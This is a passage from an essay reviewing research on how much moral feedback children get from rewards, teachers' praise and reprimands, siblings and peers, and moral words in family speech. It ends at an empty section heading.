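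Rewards can also increase helping. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* reports that Guttmann and colleagues found more 4- and 5-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. The difference from Warneken and Tomasello's result is better explained by when helping was measured. Guttmann and colleagues measured it while the reward was on offer, and Warneken and Tomasello measured it after the reward had gone. The paper instead attributes the difference to Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers getting the reward after they helped. That can't be quite right, because the adult in that experiment held out the cube while still reaching for the pen. Richard Fabes and colleagues (1989) found both effects in the same schoolchildren. Rewards made them help more at first and less later, especially if their mothers said they relied on rewards at home.

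### Kind acts that nobody rewards

Toddlers in the neutral group helped five times without reward or thanks and then went on helping almost every time, which is hard to explain if children are kind only because other people reward them. Preschoolers don't talk as if they want approval, either. Kohn, a writer on education, describes how Eisenberg and a colleague followed 4- and 5-year-olds around a preschool and asked them, after each unprompted kind act, why they had done it. None said they were trying to do what adults expected or were afraid of punishment, and very few expected to gain anything. One of the most common answers was that the other child needed help.

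This evidence is weaker than it looks. Psychologists have long known that behaviour rewarded only some of the time can last longer without rewards than behaviour rewarded every time. So praise can shape a child's habit of kindness even if most kind acts go unpraised. A 4-year-old also may not remember that a habit of helping began with a grandmother's applause.

The toddlers in the experiments may already have been rewarded for helping at home. Warneken and Tomasello argued in 2008 that socialization can't be the only source of altruism, partly because 14-month-olds "have had very few opportunities to be rewarded for helping". Dahl's home studies undercut that premise, at least for middle-class American families, where parents were already praising and encouraging help around the first birthday. By 20 months, a child in such a family could have been thanked for helping for many months, and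 helping a stranger five times without reward wouldn't cancel the effect. The experiment shows that toddlers don't need an immediate reward to help, but it doesn't show whether earlier rewards contributed to their helping.

Observers may also miss many of the rewards. A person who gets help usually smiles, relaxes or gets on with the job, and a child can see this even if nobody says "thank you". Even the silent adult in the neutral group stopped straining for the pen. The monograph *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* takes a middle position, arguing that helping doesn't depend on social reinforcement but that the pleasure 1-year-olds take in it draws on good experiences they have already had.

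The British Psychological Society's *Two-year-olds seem to find helping others as rewarding as helping themselves* describes an experiment that looked for signs that toddlers enjoy helping. Toddlers who had run out of marbles for a game opened a box for an adult who had been hanging up washing. Inside they found another marble, a clothes peg the adult could use, or a useless bit of plastic. The researchers recorded the toddlers' posture with a motion-sensing camera and rated how happy they looked. The toddlers seemed to enjoy finding a peg for the adult about as much as finding a marble for themselves.

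Counting a recipient's smile or relief as feedback would greatly increase the number of positive signals, perhaps to nearly one for every kind act that succeeds. But while a child can want a toy cube without caring about the person who hands it over, another person's relief is a reward only to a child who already likes to see people relieved. Explaining kindness by the smiles it earns therefore also requires explaining why those smiles matter to the child.

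## Approval and reprimand from teachers

At school, a whole class shares one teacher's approval and reprimands. Researchers have counted both since the 1970s, mostly to find out how teachers keep order and get pupils to work. They found that teachers often praise schoolwork, rarely praise good behaviour, and reprimand pupils more for their behaviour than for their work. But "behaviour" in these counts mostly means things like talking, fidgeting and staying seated, so probably only a small part of what teachers say to pupils is moral feedback.

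### How the counting began

Counts of teachers' approval and reprimands grew out of behaviourism, a school of psychology that explains behaviour by its consequences. *The Quality and Quantity of Teacher Verbal Feedback* (Swinson, 2004) describes an influential 1968 experiment in which Charles Madsen and colleagues asked two teachers to change how they treated three disruptive children of about seven. Explaining the rules had very little effect, and ignoring misbehaviour made it worse. When the teachers also smiled at the children and praised them for following the rules, misbehaviour fell sharply. It returned to its old level when the teachers stopped, and fell again when they resumed. Psychologists then wanted to know how often teachers praised pupils when nobody had asked them to.

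White (1975) gave the first broad estimate of how often teachers approve and disapprove, from 16 observational studies of 104 American teachers in grades 1 to 12 (ages 6 to 18). Sulla, in *The Effect of Teacher Approval on Students Social and Academic Behaviour*, puts the averages at 0.41 approvals and 0.46 disapprovals a minute, or about 25 and 28 an hour. Teachers approved more often than they disapproved in the first two grades, but approval fell sharply after grade 2, and disapproval was more common in every later grade. White called approval for good behaviour "almost non-existent". In four of the 16 studies, observers heard none in a total of 42 hours.

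Other studies in the 1970s also found that teachers expressed disapproval more often than approval. In *Natural Rates of Teacher Approval and Disapproval in Grade‐7 Classrooms*, Thomas, Presland and colleagues (1978) found that teachers in the ten New Zealand classes they observed disapproved nearly three times as often as they approved. In 402 lessons at London secondary schools, Michael Rutter and colleagues (1979) recorded about twice as many reprimands as instances of praise.

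### Why later studies found more approval

In the 1980s, approval became more common than disapproval. Nafpaktitis, Mayer and Butterworth (1985) observed 84 classrooms in Los Angeles intermediate schools and found approval at least three times as common as disapproval. Teachers gave some of this approval to pupils who were off task, and classes where they did so more often spent less time on their work.

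British researchers also found more approval than disapproval, though by a smaller margin. Merrett and Wheldall (1987) reported 1.15 approvals and 0.93 disapprovals a minute in 128 primary and middle-school classes. Wheldall, Houghton and Merrett (1989), in *Natural rates of teacher approval and disapproval in British secondary school classrooms*, found lower rates of both among 130 teachers of 11- to 16-year-olds, but again slightly more approval than disapproval. Harrop and Swinson (2000), in *Natural rates of approval and disapproval*, recorded 30 teachers with radio microphones so that they could replay every remark. These teachers approved 1.30 times a minute and disapproved 0.58 times.

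Part of this rise is due to later researchers counting more kinds of response as approval. White counted only spoken praise and encouragement. Merrett and Wheldall's observers also counted smiles, and Swinson counted a plain "yes" or a teacher's repetition of a correct answer. White's observers spent 20 seconds writing down each remark, so they could easily have missed the next one.

Wyatt and Hawkins (1987) offer the fairest comparison, having used a modified version of White's method in 35 American classrooms. They found 0.38 approvals a minute, almost the same as White, but fewer disapprovals, at 0.28 a minute. This suggests that teachers had become less critical but not more approving. However, more of their classes than of White's may have been of young children, whose teachers tend to be the most approving.

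Recent research hasn't settled on a typical rate of teacher praise. *Natural Rates of Teacher Praise in the Classroom* (Drake and Nelson, 2021) reviewed 14 studies published after 2004. Rates of general praise ranged from 2.4 to 67.9 an hour, but the studies measured praise in different ways, so it's hard to tell how much of that range reflects real differences between teachers. Rates of praise that named the particular behaviour ranged from 5.9 to 23.14 an hour. Some of the studies found more praise than reprimands, and others found the reverse. *A systematic review of performance feedback interventions* (2025) reports that secondary teachers give more reprimands than praise.

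### Praise for work, reprimands for behaviour

Researchers agree much more on what teachers approve and disapprove of. The table gives the percentage of all feedback in each category in four British studies, including one by Apter and colleagues (2010) of 141 primary-school lessons.

| | Approval of work | Disapproval of work | Approval of behaviour | Disapproval of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
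| Merrett and Wheldall, primary and middle | 50 | 16 | 6 | 28 |
| Wheldall and colleagues, secondary | 45 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Swinson, ages 5 to 16 | 57 | 11 | 4 | 28 |
| Apter and colleagues, primary | 46 | 9 | 15 | 30 |

In a 2000 review, Beaman and Wheldall found that teachers in several countries rarely praised good behaviour. The exception was St Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic, where Charlton and colleagues (1995) found that teachers approved of both work and behaviour more often than they disapproved, and that pupils were on task more than 90% of the time. Beaman and Wheldall thought these classrooms could be a model for others. However, the St Helena study included only 15 teachers, and it is easier to praise children who are already behaving well.

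Sulla reports that the teachers in Harrop and Swinson's study approved of pupils' work about 72 times an hour. They approved of behaviour about 3 times an hour and disapproved of it about 21 times. At that rate, the average pupil in a class of 25 would receive approval for good behaviour about once every eight hours of lessons.

Sulla explains the imbalance by the immediate results that teachers get from reprimands. If a teacher tells a boy to stop running around and he sits down, the teacher is more likely to use a reprimand next time. If the teacher praises a girl who is working quietly, she carries on working and the teacher sees no change. Merrett and Wheldall add that teachers expect children to behave well, and so notice only when they don't. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that teachers may approve of behaviour they don't praise. A pupil who sees others get into trouble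 may learn that her own behaviour is acceptable because nobody objects to it.

### Fifteen reprimands a lesson

Tan and Demszky (2025) provide the largest recent count of reprimands in *Do As I Say*. They analysed transcripts of 1,652 mathematics lessons that researchers had recorded in New England between 2010 and 2013. The 317 teachers taught fourth and fifth grade, when children are about 9 to 11.

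Six experienced teachers labelled a sample of the transcripts, and Tan and Demszky used these labels to train language models that classified the rest. On average, 7% of what a teacher said was a response to misbehaviour. Commands made up 2.9% of the teacher's utterances, reprimands 1.9%, and short reminders to get back on track 0.7%. Threats and exclusions were rare. The researchers looked for punitive language, so these figures don't show how often the teachers praised anyone.

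The average lesson lasted about 45 minutes and contained 787 utterances, each roughly a sentence long. About 15 of these (1.9%) were reprimands, counted across the whole class. If we divide them equally among 25 pupils, each pupil receives about three reprimands every five lessons. If we assume instead that every pupil hears every reprimand, each hears about 75 in five lessons.

The two answers differ 25-fold because the first counts each reprimand once and the second counts it once for every child in the room. The first is closer to a count of feedback, because when a teacher tells Daniel to stop poking Maria, only Daniel gets feedback. The reprimand is at most moral input for the other pupils, some of whom won't be listening or won't have seen what Daniel did.

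A reprimand to a group, such as "Be quiet, all of you", is feedback for everyone who was talking, so dividing it by 25 undercounts it. Swinson found that teachers directed most of their feedback at individuals, which suggests that the number of reprimands per pupil is nearer 0.6 than 15. Tan and Demszky could not check this in the lessons they studied, because the transcripts don't show which pupil the teacher was talking to.

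By either calculation of what teachers say directly to each child, a pupil gets much less correction in class than a toddler gets at home. All the responses to misbehaviour that Tan and Demszky counted, including commands, come to about 55 sentences a lesson, or about 3 an hour for each of 25 pupils. The mothers in Dahl's study stepped in 10.3 times an hour, and Dahl counted whole episodes rather than single sentences.

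Dividing by 25 also assumes that the number of reprimands doesn't depend much on class size. Tan and Demszky found more reprimands in larger classes, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. They report 3.9 more reprimands an hour for each additional pupil, so five extra pupils would more than double the total.

### The pupils who get most of the reprimands

Few pupils are likely to receive the average number of reprimands. If five pupils in the class of 25 got 12 of the 15 reprimands, each of them would get more than two per lesson, while the other 20 would each get about one every seven lessons. These proportions are invented, but several studies suggest that feedback is lopsided in this way.

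Russell and Lin (1977) compared the ten best-behaved and ten worst-behaved pupils in one Australian class of 37. The teacher gave the badly behaved pupils more attention of every kind, including for the things they did right. Fry (1983) found that problem pupils received more negative attention than their classmates but less positive attention, and that the differences grew over four months. Strain and colleagues (1983) observed 19 teachers of children up to about the age of eight. Of the children teachers rated as poorly adjusted to school, 82% never got a positive response when they did as they were told, compared with 27% of the children with high ratings.

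These studies conflict over whether difficult pupils get more or less praise than others. Russell and Lin watched only one teacher, so their finding about praise is weaker. Reprimands are concentrated on some children because those children break the rules more often and teachers probably watch them more closely. Sulla adds that a child who gets little other attention may enjoy even a reprimand and misbehave again to get another.

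Researchers could settle the matter by following individual children instead of teachers. In *Effect of transporting an evidence-based, violence prevention intervention to Jamaican preschools*, observers watched three children in each class, five minutes at a time, for a total of an hour per child. They counted the praise, critical comments and other responses that the teacher directed at each child. But three children would be too few to show the full spread in a class where a few pupils get most of the reprimands.

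If reprimands are this concentrated, the average is a poor guide to how much correction a child needs to become decent. The children who receive the most are mainly those who behave worst, and many well-behaved children receive almost none.

### How much of it is moral

The British studies don't separate moral feedback from feedback about order. Swinson defines social behaviour as classroom manners, rules and routines, such as settling down to work, staying seated, putting a hand up and lining up properly. Most of these are matters of convention. Of the eight kinds of off-task behaviour Swinson lists, only "disturbing other pupils" clearly includes moral offences, such as damaging someone's work or making demeaning comments. That category also includes humming and whistling.

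Approval is just as mixed. Sulla's examples of positive comments on social behaviour include thanking a boy for helping another with his spellings and telling a class that it was good to hear less chat.

Observations in preschools give a better idea of the moral share. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) recorded rule-breaking by 3- to 5-year-olds in California. A judge classified each act as moral or conventional, and counted making a mess as conventional. Early results from four preschools covered 48 moral and 50 conventional transgressions.

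Adults responded to nearly all the conventional transgressions but to only 37.5% of the moral ones, and left most of the rest to the children. As a result, moral transgressions made up half of the total but only about a quarter of those that adults responded to. In one of the four schools, which used the Montessori method, teachers didn't respond to any moral transgressions.

That is a much larger share than the 6% Dahl found among toddlers at home, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Dahl counted acts that put the child in danger, which hardly fit either of Nucci and Turiel's categories, and children in a preschool are around far more children they could hit or take toys from. The preschool figure also comes from only 12 hours of observation, if the researchers completed both planned 90-minute visits to each school. If so, adults responded to a moral transgression only once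 or twice an hour in a whole preschool.

The later report on all ten preschools, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978), also found that adults initiated almost all the responses to conventional transgressions, but that adults and children responded to moral ones equally often. Children who had seen the events agreed with the researchers' classification 83% of the time, so the distinction was not just imposed by psychologists.

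Dahl found that mothers insisted more firmly when a toddler hurt someone, but Nucci and Turiel found that preschool teachers responded with almost exactly the same intensity to moral and conventional transgressions. The children therefore could not have relied on the force of a teacher's reaction to tell the two apart. One teacher had an outburst over a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon. Teachers' words were more informative, because they often mentioned the victim's injury or feelings after a moral transgression but mostly gave commands or requests after a conventional one.

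Nobody has divided the reprimands in Tan and Demszky's mathematics lessons into moral and other reprimands in the same way. If between 6% and 25% of the 15 reprimands per lesson were moral, the whole class would hear between one and four moral reprimands a lesson, and the average pupil would receive one every 6 to 25 lessons. The lower end of the range may be more realistic, because 10-year-olds sitting at desks have fewer opportunities to hurt each other than preschoolers at play. They have more opportunities on the playground and in the corridor, but these lesson recordings don't include what teachers said there.

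## Correction by siblings and other children

Children on a playground get much of their moral feedback from one another, especially from the child they have just wronged. An adult can tell a child that snatching a toy is wrong, but the child who lost it can also scream, snatch it back or refuse to play.

Suppose Leo, who is five, pulls a spade out of Omar's hands in a sandpit. Omar yells "I had it first!" and starts to cry, so Leo finds out at once that Omar minds, and roughly why. Omar grabs for the spade and hits Leo on the arm, which gives Leo a reason to regret the snatching even if he doesn't care how Omar feels. Ana, who is digging next to them, tells Leo to give it back. She has nothing to gain, so her objection is more impartial than Omar's. Omar runs to the teacher, who asks him to tell Leo how he felt. Ten minutes later, Omar won't let Leo join his game.

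Leo got six responses to one act, and an observer who counted only what teachers say would have recorded at most one of them. On another day, he might get the spade with almost no response if Omar is afraid of him, Ana is looking the other way, and the teacher is busy with another child's shoelaces.

### How often siblings quarrel

In *The Essential Ingredients of Successful Sibling Relationships*, Kramer (2010) cites a study by Perlman and Ross in which siblings aged 2 to 4 had 7.65 disputes an hour when they were together, or about one every eight minutes. The average dispute had almost 11 moves, counting each thing either child said or did as one move.

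Recorded conflict rates are lower for older siblings, at least partly because of how researchers counted. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999), in *Parental Responses to Sibling Conflict*, put wireless microphones on the children in 88 families, who were mostly between 3 and 9 years old. They recorded about 2.6 conflicts in 45 minutes, or 3.5 an hour. But they counted a conflict only if the children opposed each other over at least three turns of speech, so they might have left out a boy grabbing his sister's doll and running off while she screamed. Kramer later called this rate comparable to the one for younger siblings, but it is less than half as high, even though the recordings were made in the late afternoon, when tired and hungry children are likely to quarrel more.

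The three-turn rule may also explain why the older pairs in the microphone study had more conflicts than the younger ones, since older children are better at arguing. A column from the American hospital Dayton Children's cites research that found the opposite, with about six conflicts an hour when the siblings were younger and four when they were older.

In *Young Children's Aggression and Self-Assertion During Sibling Conflict*, Martin (1997) counted single acts rather than quarrels. Observers spent nine hours with each of 40 families when the two children were about 2½ and 4½, and nine more hours two years later. In nine hours, the average child physically attacked their sibling about 11 times, for example by hitting, kicking or pushing, and made about 53 milder physical moves, such as grabbing a toy or blocking a doorway.

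All these rates apply to time siblings spend together. Martin's observers stopped recording if somebody turned on the television or the children went into different rooms. At Perlman and Ross's rate, a child who plays with a sister for two hours a day might have 15 disputes with her in that time.

Parents leave many of these disputes alone. In the microphone study, mothers stayed out of about 45% of conflicts and fathers out of 56%, although they were listening over a loudspeaker. Ross and Martin (1995), in *The Development of Aggression within Sibling Conflict*, report that parents responded to half of the physical aggression between siblings. If we apply that rate to Martin's count, the average child attacked a sibling 1.2 times an hour, and a parent responded about 0.6 times an hour. This is close to the 0.67 moral corrections an hour that Dahl found among toddlers, though the match is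 partly luck, because Dahl counted whole episodes and included attacks on parents and pets. Siblings therefore have the chance to object to about twice as many attacks as parents respond to.

### What children object to

When children correct each other, they are usually objecting to a moral offense. In the first four preschools that Nucci and Turiel reported on, children responded to 82.5% of the moral transgressions but only 4 of the 50 conventional ones. In 3 of those 4 cases, the child was copying an adult's response. About nine in ten of the transgressions children responded to were moral, compared with about a quarter for the adults in the same schools and 6% for the mothers in Dahl's study.

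In Nucci and Turiel's full study of ten preschools, children left responding to conventional transgressions almost entirely to adults, so the children's own objections must also have been mostly moral. Nucci and Nucci (1982) found a similar pattern among older schoolchildren.

The explanation is probably self-interest. A child has more reason to mind a classmate taking the blocks than eating in the block corner. In the first four preschools, the children who responded to moral transgressions were almost always the victims. Two thirds of their responses were emotional, such as crying or angry commands, and in a third of cases they hit back or did something else physical. Only 36% of the responses mentioned an injury or a loss.

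Victims also aren't impartial judges of who is in the wrong. According to the textbook chapter *Sibling Relationships*, Dunn and Munn (1987) found that over half of young siblings' conflicts were about property. In these conflicts both children may shout "It's mine!", and at least one of them is usually mistaken or lying. An observer who counts every protest as moral feedback will therefore include many from the child who snatched the toy.

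Martin counted what siblings said when they argued, and the average child gave a reason such as "I had it first" about 44 times in nine hours. Reasons that mentioned feelings, such as "you'll make her cry", came up only 0.83 times in the same period. Dahl found that mothers who gave a reason for objecting to a moral offense, by contrast, usually mentioned the harm. Children provide far more examples of people being upset than adults do, but it is mostly adults who explain how the upset relates to the act.

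Children who do wrong don't often show that they have understood the correction. Kramer reports that expressions of concern, comfort or apology made up less than 5% of the moves in conflicts between siblings aged 2 to 8. The feedback may still have an effect, since a child can be too angry to apologize but hesitate before grabbing next time.

### Telling an adult

A child who is too small to win a fight can get help from someone bigger. Ingram (2009) studied tattling among 3- and 4-year-olds in two Belfast preschools and found that children reported bad behavior more readily than good. Ingram and Bering (2010) also reported on tattling in two preschools. Most of what the children told someone else about a classmate's behavior was tattling. It was usually true, and adults didn't often ignore it.

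This makes tattling a fairly reliable way for adults to find out about offenses they didn't see. But the children rarely told on somebody for wronging another child. Dominant children tattled more, as did children whom teachers described as hurting others through their relationships, for example by leaving them out. Some tattling may therefore be a way to get a rival into trouble. If the report is true, the offender still gets accurate feedback, but may learn mainly to stay on good terms with the dominant children.

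A child can bring an adult by crying, without saying anything. Ross and Martin found that parents were more likely to respond to aggression between siblings if the victim had cried, and that younger siblings cried more than older ones. A child whose sibling cries easily may therefore get more correction, from both the sibling and a parent, than a child who hits just as hard but whose sibling rarely cries.

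Children also involve adults more in some settings than in others. In Nucci and Turiel's early results, children asked for an adult's help in about a third of the moral events at one preschool and in none at another.

### Objecting on someone else's behalf

Experiments show that children will object to a wrong even if it does them no harm. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* reviews several of these experiments. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) found that 3-year-olds protested when someone broke the rules of a simple game. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that 3-year-olds protested against harmful acts equally strongly whether or not the offender belonged to their own group, but protested more against breaches of a game's rules when the offender did belong to it. The children seem to have thought that everyone must avoid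 harming others, but that only some people have to follow their rules for the game.

Another experiment tested whether bystanders tattle to uphold a rule or only because they fear that the victim will blame them. In *Young children tattle to enforce moral norms*, children watched a puppet destroy either something that mattered to another puppet, such as its artwork, or something whose loss harmed nobody. The paper favors the first explanation. Young children can also punish offenders without saying anything. *Tattling as Punishment*, a 2019 conference paper, cites studies in which children withheld help or attractive things from someone who hadn't cooperated. Omar's refusal to play with Leo is similar, except that Omar was the victim.

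Protesting to a puppet takes less courage than confronting a classmate. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) studied how real peers correct each other, with 376 children aged 5 to 8 from eight societies. The children learned the rules of a new sorting game, and some then watched another child sort by a different rule. In all eight societies, children intervened more often when the other child broke the rule they had learned themselves than when the other child followed it. These interventions predicted whether the other child switched to the watcher's rule, so the correction seems to have worked.

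The societies differed in how much children intervened and in whether they relied more on words or on gestures and actions. Rural children protested as much as urban children or more, according to Medical Xpress' *Children will confront their peers, but how they do so varies* (2021). The researchers had expected fewer direct protests in small rural communities, where everyone knows everyone else and people can leave enforcement to gossip and reputation. They don't yet know whether children learn how to intervene from adults and older children.

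A sorting rule is a convention, so these results don't fit easily with those from the California preschools, where children almost never objected to breaches of convention. Two differences could explain this. In the preschools, teachers could deal with a child who ate in the wrong place, whereas in the experiment only the children could enforce the rule. The experimenters had also just taught them the rule, which probably made it seem important. If these differences are the explanation, children are able to correct each other about conventions but have little need to when an adult is doing it.

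The same caution applies to objections on behalf of a victim. Three-year-olds will defend a puppet when they are the only witness and the experimenter has made the offense hard to miss. In ordinary preschools, the children who responded were almost always the victims, and few children tattled about wrongs to others. A child like Leo should therefore hear objections far more often from a victim like Omar than from a bystander like Ana.

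### When the snatcher keeps the toy

The biggest weakness of correction by other children is that the offender often gets what he wanted. Patterson, Littman and Bricker argued in 1967, after observing nursery schools, that victims often reward aggression by giving in. If Leo tries to take Omar's spade and Omar cries and lets go, Leo has evidence that he hurt someone, but he also gets the spade. He may take more notice of the crying if he already cares about Omar, but otherwise he learns that he can get things by taking them from other children.

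Resistance doesn't necessarily teach the right lesson either. Muta (1976), in *Assertive-Aggressive Behavior in Nursery School Children*, set out to test whether classmates' reactions shape aggression in this way. The prediction was that a child whose aggression succeeded would do the same thing to the same victim next time, while a child who met with a bad outcome would change something, possibly the victim. If Omar hits back hard enough, Leo may decide that it's wrong to take spades, or he may start taking them from somebody smaller.

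Hildy Ross and others (1994) studied 4-year-olds and their 2-year-old siblings. According to Kramer and colleagues, the study found that when parents stayed out of a conflict, the children broke rules of fairness and the older one dominated. Two children in the same family can therefore get opposite feedback for the same act. For example, an older child who grabs a toy might get to keep it, while the younger one might be shoved for grabbing it back.

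A parent who stays out of a fight may also send an unintended message. Kramer and colleagues point out that the children can't be sure whether the parent approves, expects them to sort it out themselves, or just wants to avoid the argument. Scolding only one of two children who are hitting each other is ambiguous too. Martin's coders treated it as a prohibition for the child who was scolded and as approval for the other, and the children may well have seen it the same way.

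Parents' intervention seems to help young siblings argue better. Perlman and Ross (1997) found that conflicts between 2- and 4-year-olds became less intense after the mother stepped in, and that the children then cried less and reasoned more. Kramer and colleagues found that fights were likely to continue when parents ignored them. They also found that conflicts in which parents intervened were longer on average, but this could be because parents wait and step in only when a quarrel doesn't end on its own.

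Siblings can also teach each other to fight. In Martin's study, younger children were more physical in conflicts at about 4½ if their older sibling had been more physical two years earlier. They may have copied the older child or learned to defend themselves, or the two may have inherited similar temperaments. Physical aggression still fell as the children grew, from about 13 acts per child in nine hours to about 9. Older sons whose parents had more often told them to stop fighting tended to be less physical at age 6, so some of the decline may be due to the parents rather than the younger siblings.

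## Moral words in the speech children hear

Most of what adults say in front of a child isn't a response to anything the child did, but some of it is still moral input, such as a grandmother's question about whether a game was fair. Researchers have searched transcripts of family talk for moral words, and their counts suggest that a child hears tens of thousands a year, mostly in sentences that don't judge anybody's conduct.

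### Where the transcripts come from

A corpus of child-directed speech is a collection of transcripts of what adults say to children, usually with the children's replies. The best-known source is CHILDES, the Child Language Data Exchange System, which Brian MacWhinney and Catherine Snow founded in 1984. Before that, researchers shared transcripts on paper. MacWhinney and Snow (1990), in *The Child Language Data Exchange System*, recall that the psychologist Roger Brown lent out copies of conversations with three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. MacWhinney and Snow persuaded researchers to donate their transcripts and developed a standard format so that one program could search them all.

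The archive has since grown to 436 collections with 74 million words from 16,382 children and their caregivers, according to *Four Decades of Open Language Science* (Kempe, Brooks and Gillis, 2024). Most of the recordings are of children under 5 with their families.

CHILDES is not a representative sample of childhoods. Several early donors, including both founders, recorded their own children, and the children of language researchers may well hear more patient explanation than most. Many recordings cover play, meals or reading, when adults have a reason to talk. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what adults say to children than of how much they say in a day.

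### Three ways to find moral talk

The easiest method is to search for words on a list. Researchers often use the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which is based on a theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Its second version has about 2,000 words.

A word list doesn't show how a speaker is using a word. A search for "good" and "bad" will also find "good soup" and "bad weather", and a search for "fair" will find "a trip to the fair". Even words about someone's conduct can be misleading. In one CHILDES transcript, MacWhinney's son Mark makes a pie out of his breakfast, and MacWhinney calls it "a beautiful mess". A program would record this as approval, but Mark's two-year-old brother, Ross, says it's "not nice".

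The dictionary also suits speech to adults better than speech to toddlers. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* gives "compassion", "brutality" and "overthrowing" as example entries, and few parents say these words to a 2-year-old. The dictionary also leaves out "naughty" and "hit". A different word list could give a very different count, since *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) found that 89.5% of the words in a third version of the dictionary were in neither of the first two.

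Hand coding, in which people read each sentence and decide whether it is moral, avoids the soup problem, but people disagree about what is moral. For *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the main study of CHILDES, members of the public judged sentences from the transcripts. Their agreement score was only 0.25 out of a possible 1. Even the sentences that most of them accepted as moral can be doubtful examples. One was "why don't you throw that in the trash", presumably accepted because dirt counts as degradation.

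The third method uses a language model to extend the human judgments to sentences nobody has read. Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, used a model to find the hand-coded sentences closest in meaning to each new sentence, and gave the new sentence the label that most of them had. This can detect moral talk that contains no moral word, such as "sweetheart one's enough", said to a child taking more than a fair share. But it also labelled "Yes, you are going" as moral because the sentence expressed a parent's authority, and the children's sentences it labelled moral often contained words like "sticky", "smelly" and "drink". Ramezani and colleagues are cautious about these results because all the hand-coded sentences contained a word from the dictionary and the new ones did not.

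### Which moral words come first

The 2024 study covers about a million sentences from 44 CHILDES collections, 626,407 by caregivers and 384,695 by children. The main analysis follows children from age 1 to 6. About 31,000 sentences contained a word from the dictionary. The researchers then removed those in which the word didn't seem to have a moral sense. To do this, they used judgments of 1,371 sentences, each judged by about seven people.

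Words about care and harm are the first moral words children use, and they stay the most common. They make up more than 95% of 1-year-olds' moral language, and 2-year-olds' most typical moral words include "help", "hug", "safe" and "hurt". This is weaker evidence of early morality than it seems, because a toddler who says "help me" usually wants help with a practical task, such as opening a jar. Talk of fairness and cheating grows to more than 10% of children's moral language by age 6, and talk of authority reaches 5% by age 5. Talk of loyalty and betrayal never exceeds 2%.

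In conversations about fairness, caregivers talk more about being fair and children more about cheating. Children also say that something isn't fair more often than they say it is. Ramezani and colleagues think that caregivers are trying to teach fairness. The children may be complaining, like the preschoolers Nucci and Turiel observed, who objected mainly to wrongs done to themselves. Children's talk about what is "mine" and "yours" peaks at age 2, much earlier than their talk about fairness, and its moral uses peak at 3.

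Adults' emphasis also seems to change as children grow. Caregivers of 7- to 11-year-olds talked about fairness more often than about harm, although CHILDES has far fewer recordings at these ages. Emphasis differed less between social groups than between ages. The 2022 study also covered a separate set of recordings of 4-year-olds from Black and white families, both working-class and better off. Care and harm was the most common theme in every group.

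Ramezani and colleagues also tested whether the transcripts contain enough information to recognize moral matters elsewhere. They trained a simple program on the moral sentences and used it to identify moral content in tweets, Reddit comments and descriptions of everyday social rules. Its accuracy was 54% to 63% when its word meanings came from a large body of adult text, compared with 50% for guessing, and 49% to 54% when they came only from CHILDES.

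The researchers conclude that the moral information in family talk can generalize to new situations. That is true of the program trained on more text, but most of its advantage came from text that toddlers haven't read. The result doesn't rule out that children can learn from such talk, because the program was a very weak learner. It averaged the meanings of the words in a sentence and ignored their order, so it couldn't have told "Leo hit Omar" from "Omar hit Leo".

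### Two children's moral conversations

In *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008) searched CHILDES for conversations containing words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean", then examined how the speakers used them, which word counts alone don't show. They found 1,333 moral conversations between two children and the adults around them, from when the children were 2½ until they were 5.

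The children were more often active than passive in these conversations. They mainly gave or asked for reasons, expressed feelings, and approved or disapproved, and they tended to talk about what other people did or were like. A child who asks why a playmate was mean gets moral input when she wants it and without having done anything wrong, so an observer who counted only corrections would miss the conversation.

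The two children also differed substantially in their moral sensibilities, so we can't safely generalize from either to children in general. The recordings cover only a small part of the children's lives, so dividing the 1,333 conversations by the number of days doesn't give a daily rate.

### What children overhear

Children also hear adults talk to each other, and might learn a lot about morality from gossip about a selfish colleague or an unfaithful uncle. But adults seem to talk about morality less than they think. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 Americans how much of their conversation touched on morality, and the average answer was 21.5%. Another 542 Americans had carried a recorder that switched on briefly several times an hour. Of the 50,961 snippets of talk, only 4.7% had moral content. In a third study, a language model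 classified 2.2% of private Facebook posts as having moral content.

Part of the gap between 21.5% and 4.7% probably arises because people estimated how many whole conversations touched on morality, while the coders judged short snippets. If two friends talk for half an hour and spend one minute discussing a cheating husband, the conversation counts as moral but most of its snippets don't.

The 4.7% figure is also uncertain. The coders' agreement score implies that they disagreed on about one snippet in ten, twice as many as they classified as moral. They also used a generous definition of moral talk, with examples that include "I love you too sweet pea" and a remark that something looks disgusting.

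The people recorded were participants in a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated, and adults over 65. None of the recordings were made to study what children hear. Parents might moralize more when a child is listening, or they might gossip less. If the figure holds for parents, a child who overhears 100 snippets of adult talk in a day would hear about five with moral content, and would probably not understand all of them.

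### Stories, books and television

Some of the moral talk in CHILDES is clearly about fictional characters. Ramezani and colleagues' examples include a caregiver saying "they did steal the honey" and a child objecting that the dragon can't even kill the knight. Stories can introduce theft, betrayal and rescue to children who see little of them at home.

Counts based on conversation include a book only if somebody reads or discusses it during a recording, and they miss what children hear on television. Day-long recordings could help capture more of the reading and talk about books. In *Time to Talk*, Bang, Mora and colleagues (2025) had 2-year-olds in 90 English- and Spanish-speaking American families wear a recorder in a vest, and transcribed the hour or so in which adults talked to each child most. Families varied a great deal in how they spent that time, which included reading together,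 playing and cooking. Some caregivers also talked more than others regardless of the activity.

Bang and colleagues measured features of speech that help children learn language, such as the variety of words, but did not measure its moral content. They cite earlier research showing that books contain rarer words than conversation. If books also contain more moral words, a child whose parents read to her every night could hear words like "honest" and "cruel" much more often than a child who hears only conversation.

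### Moral words per year

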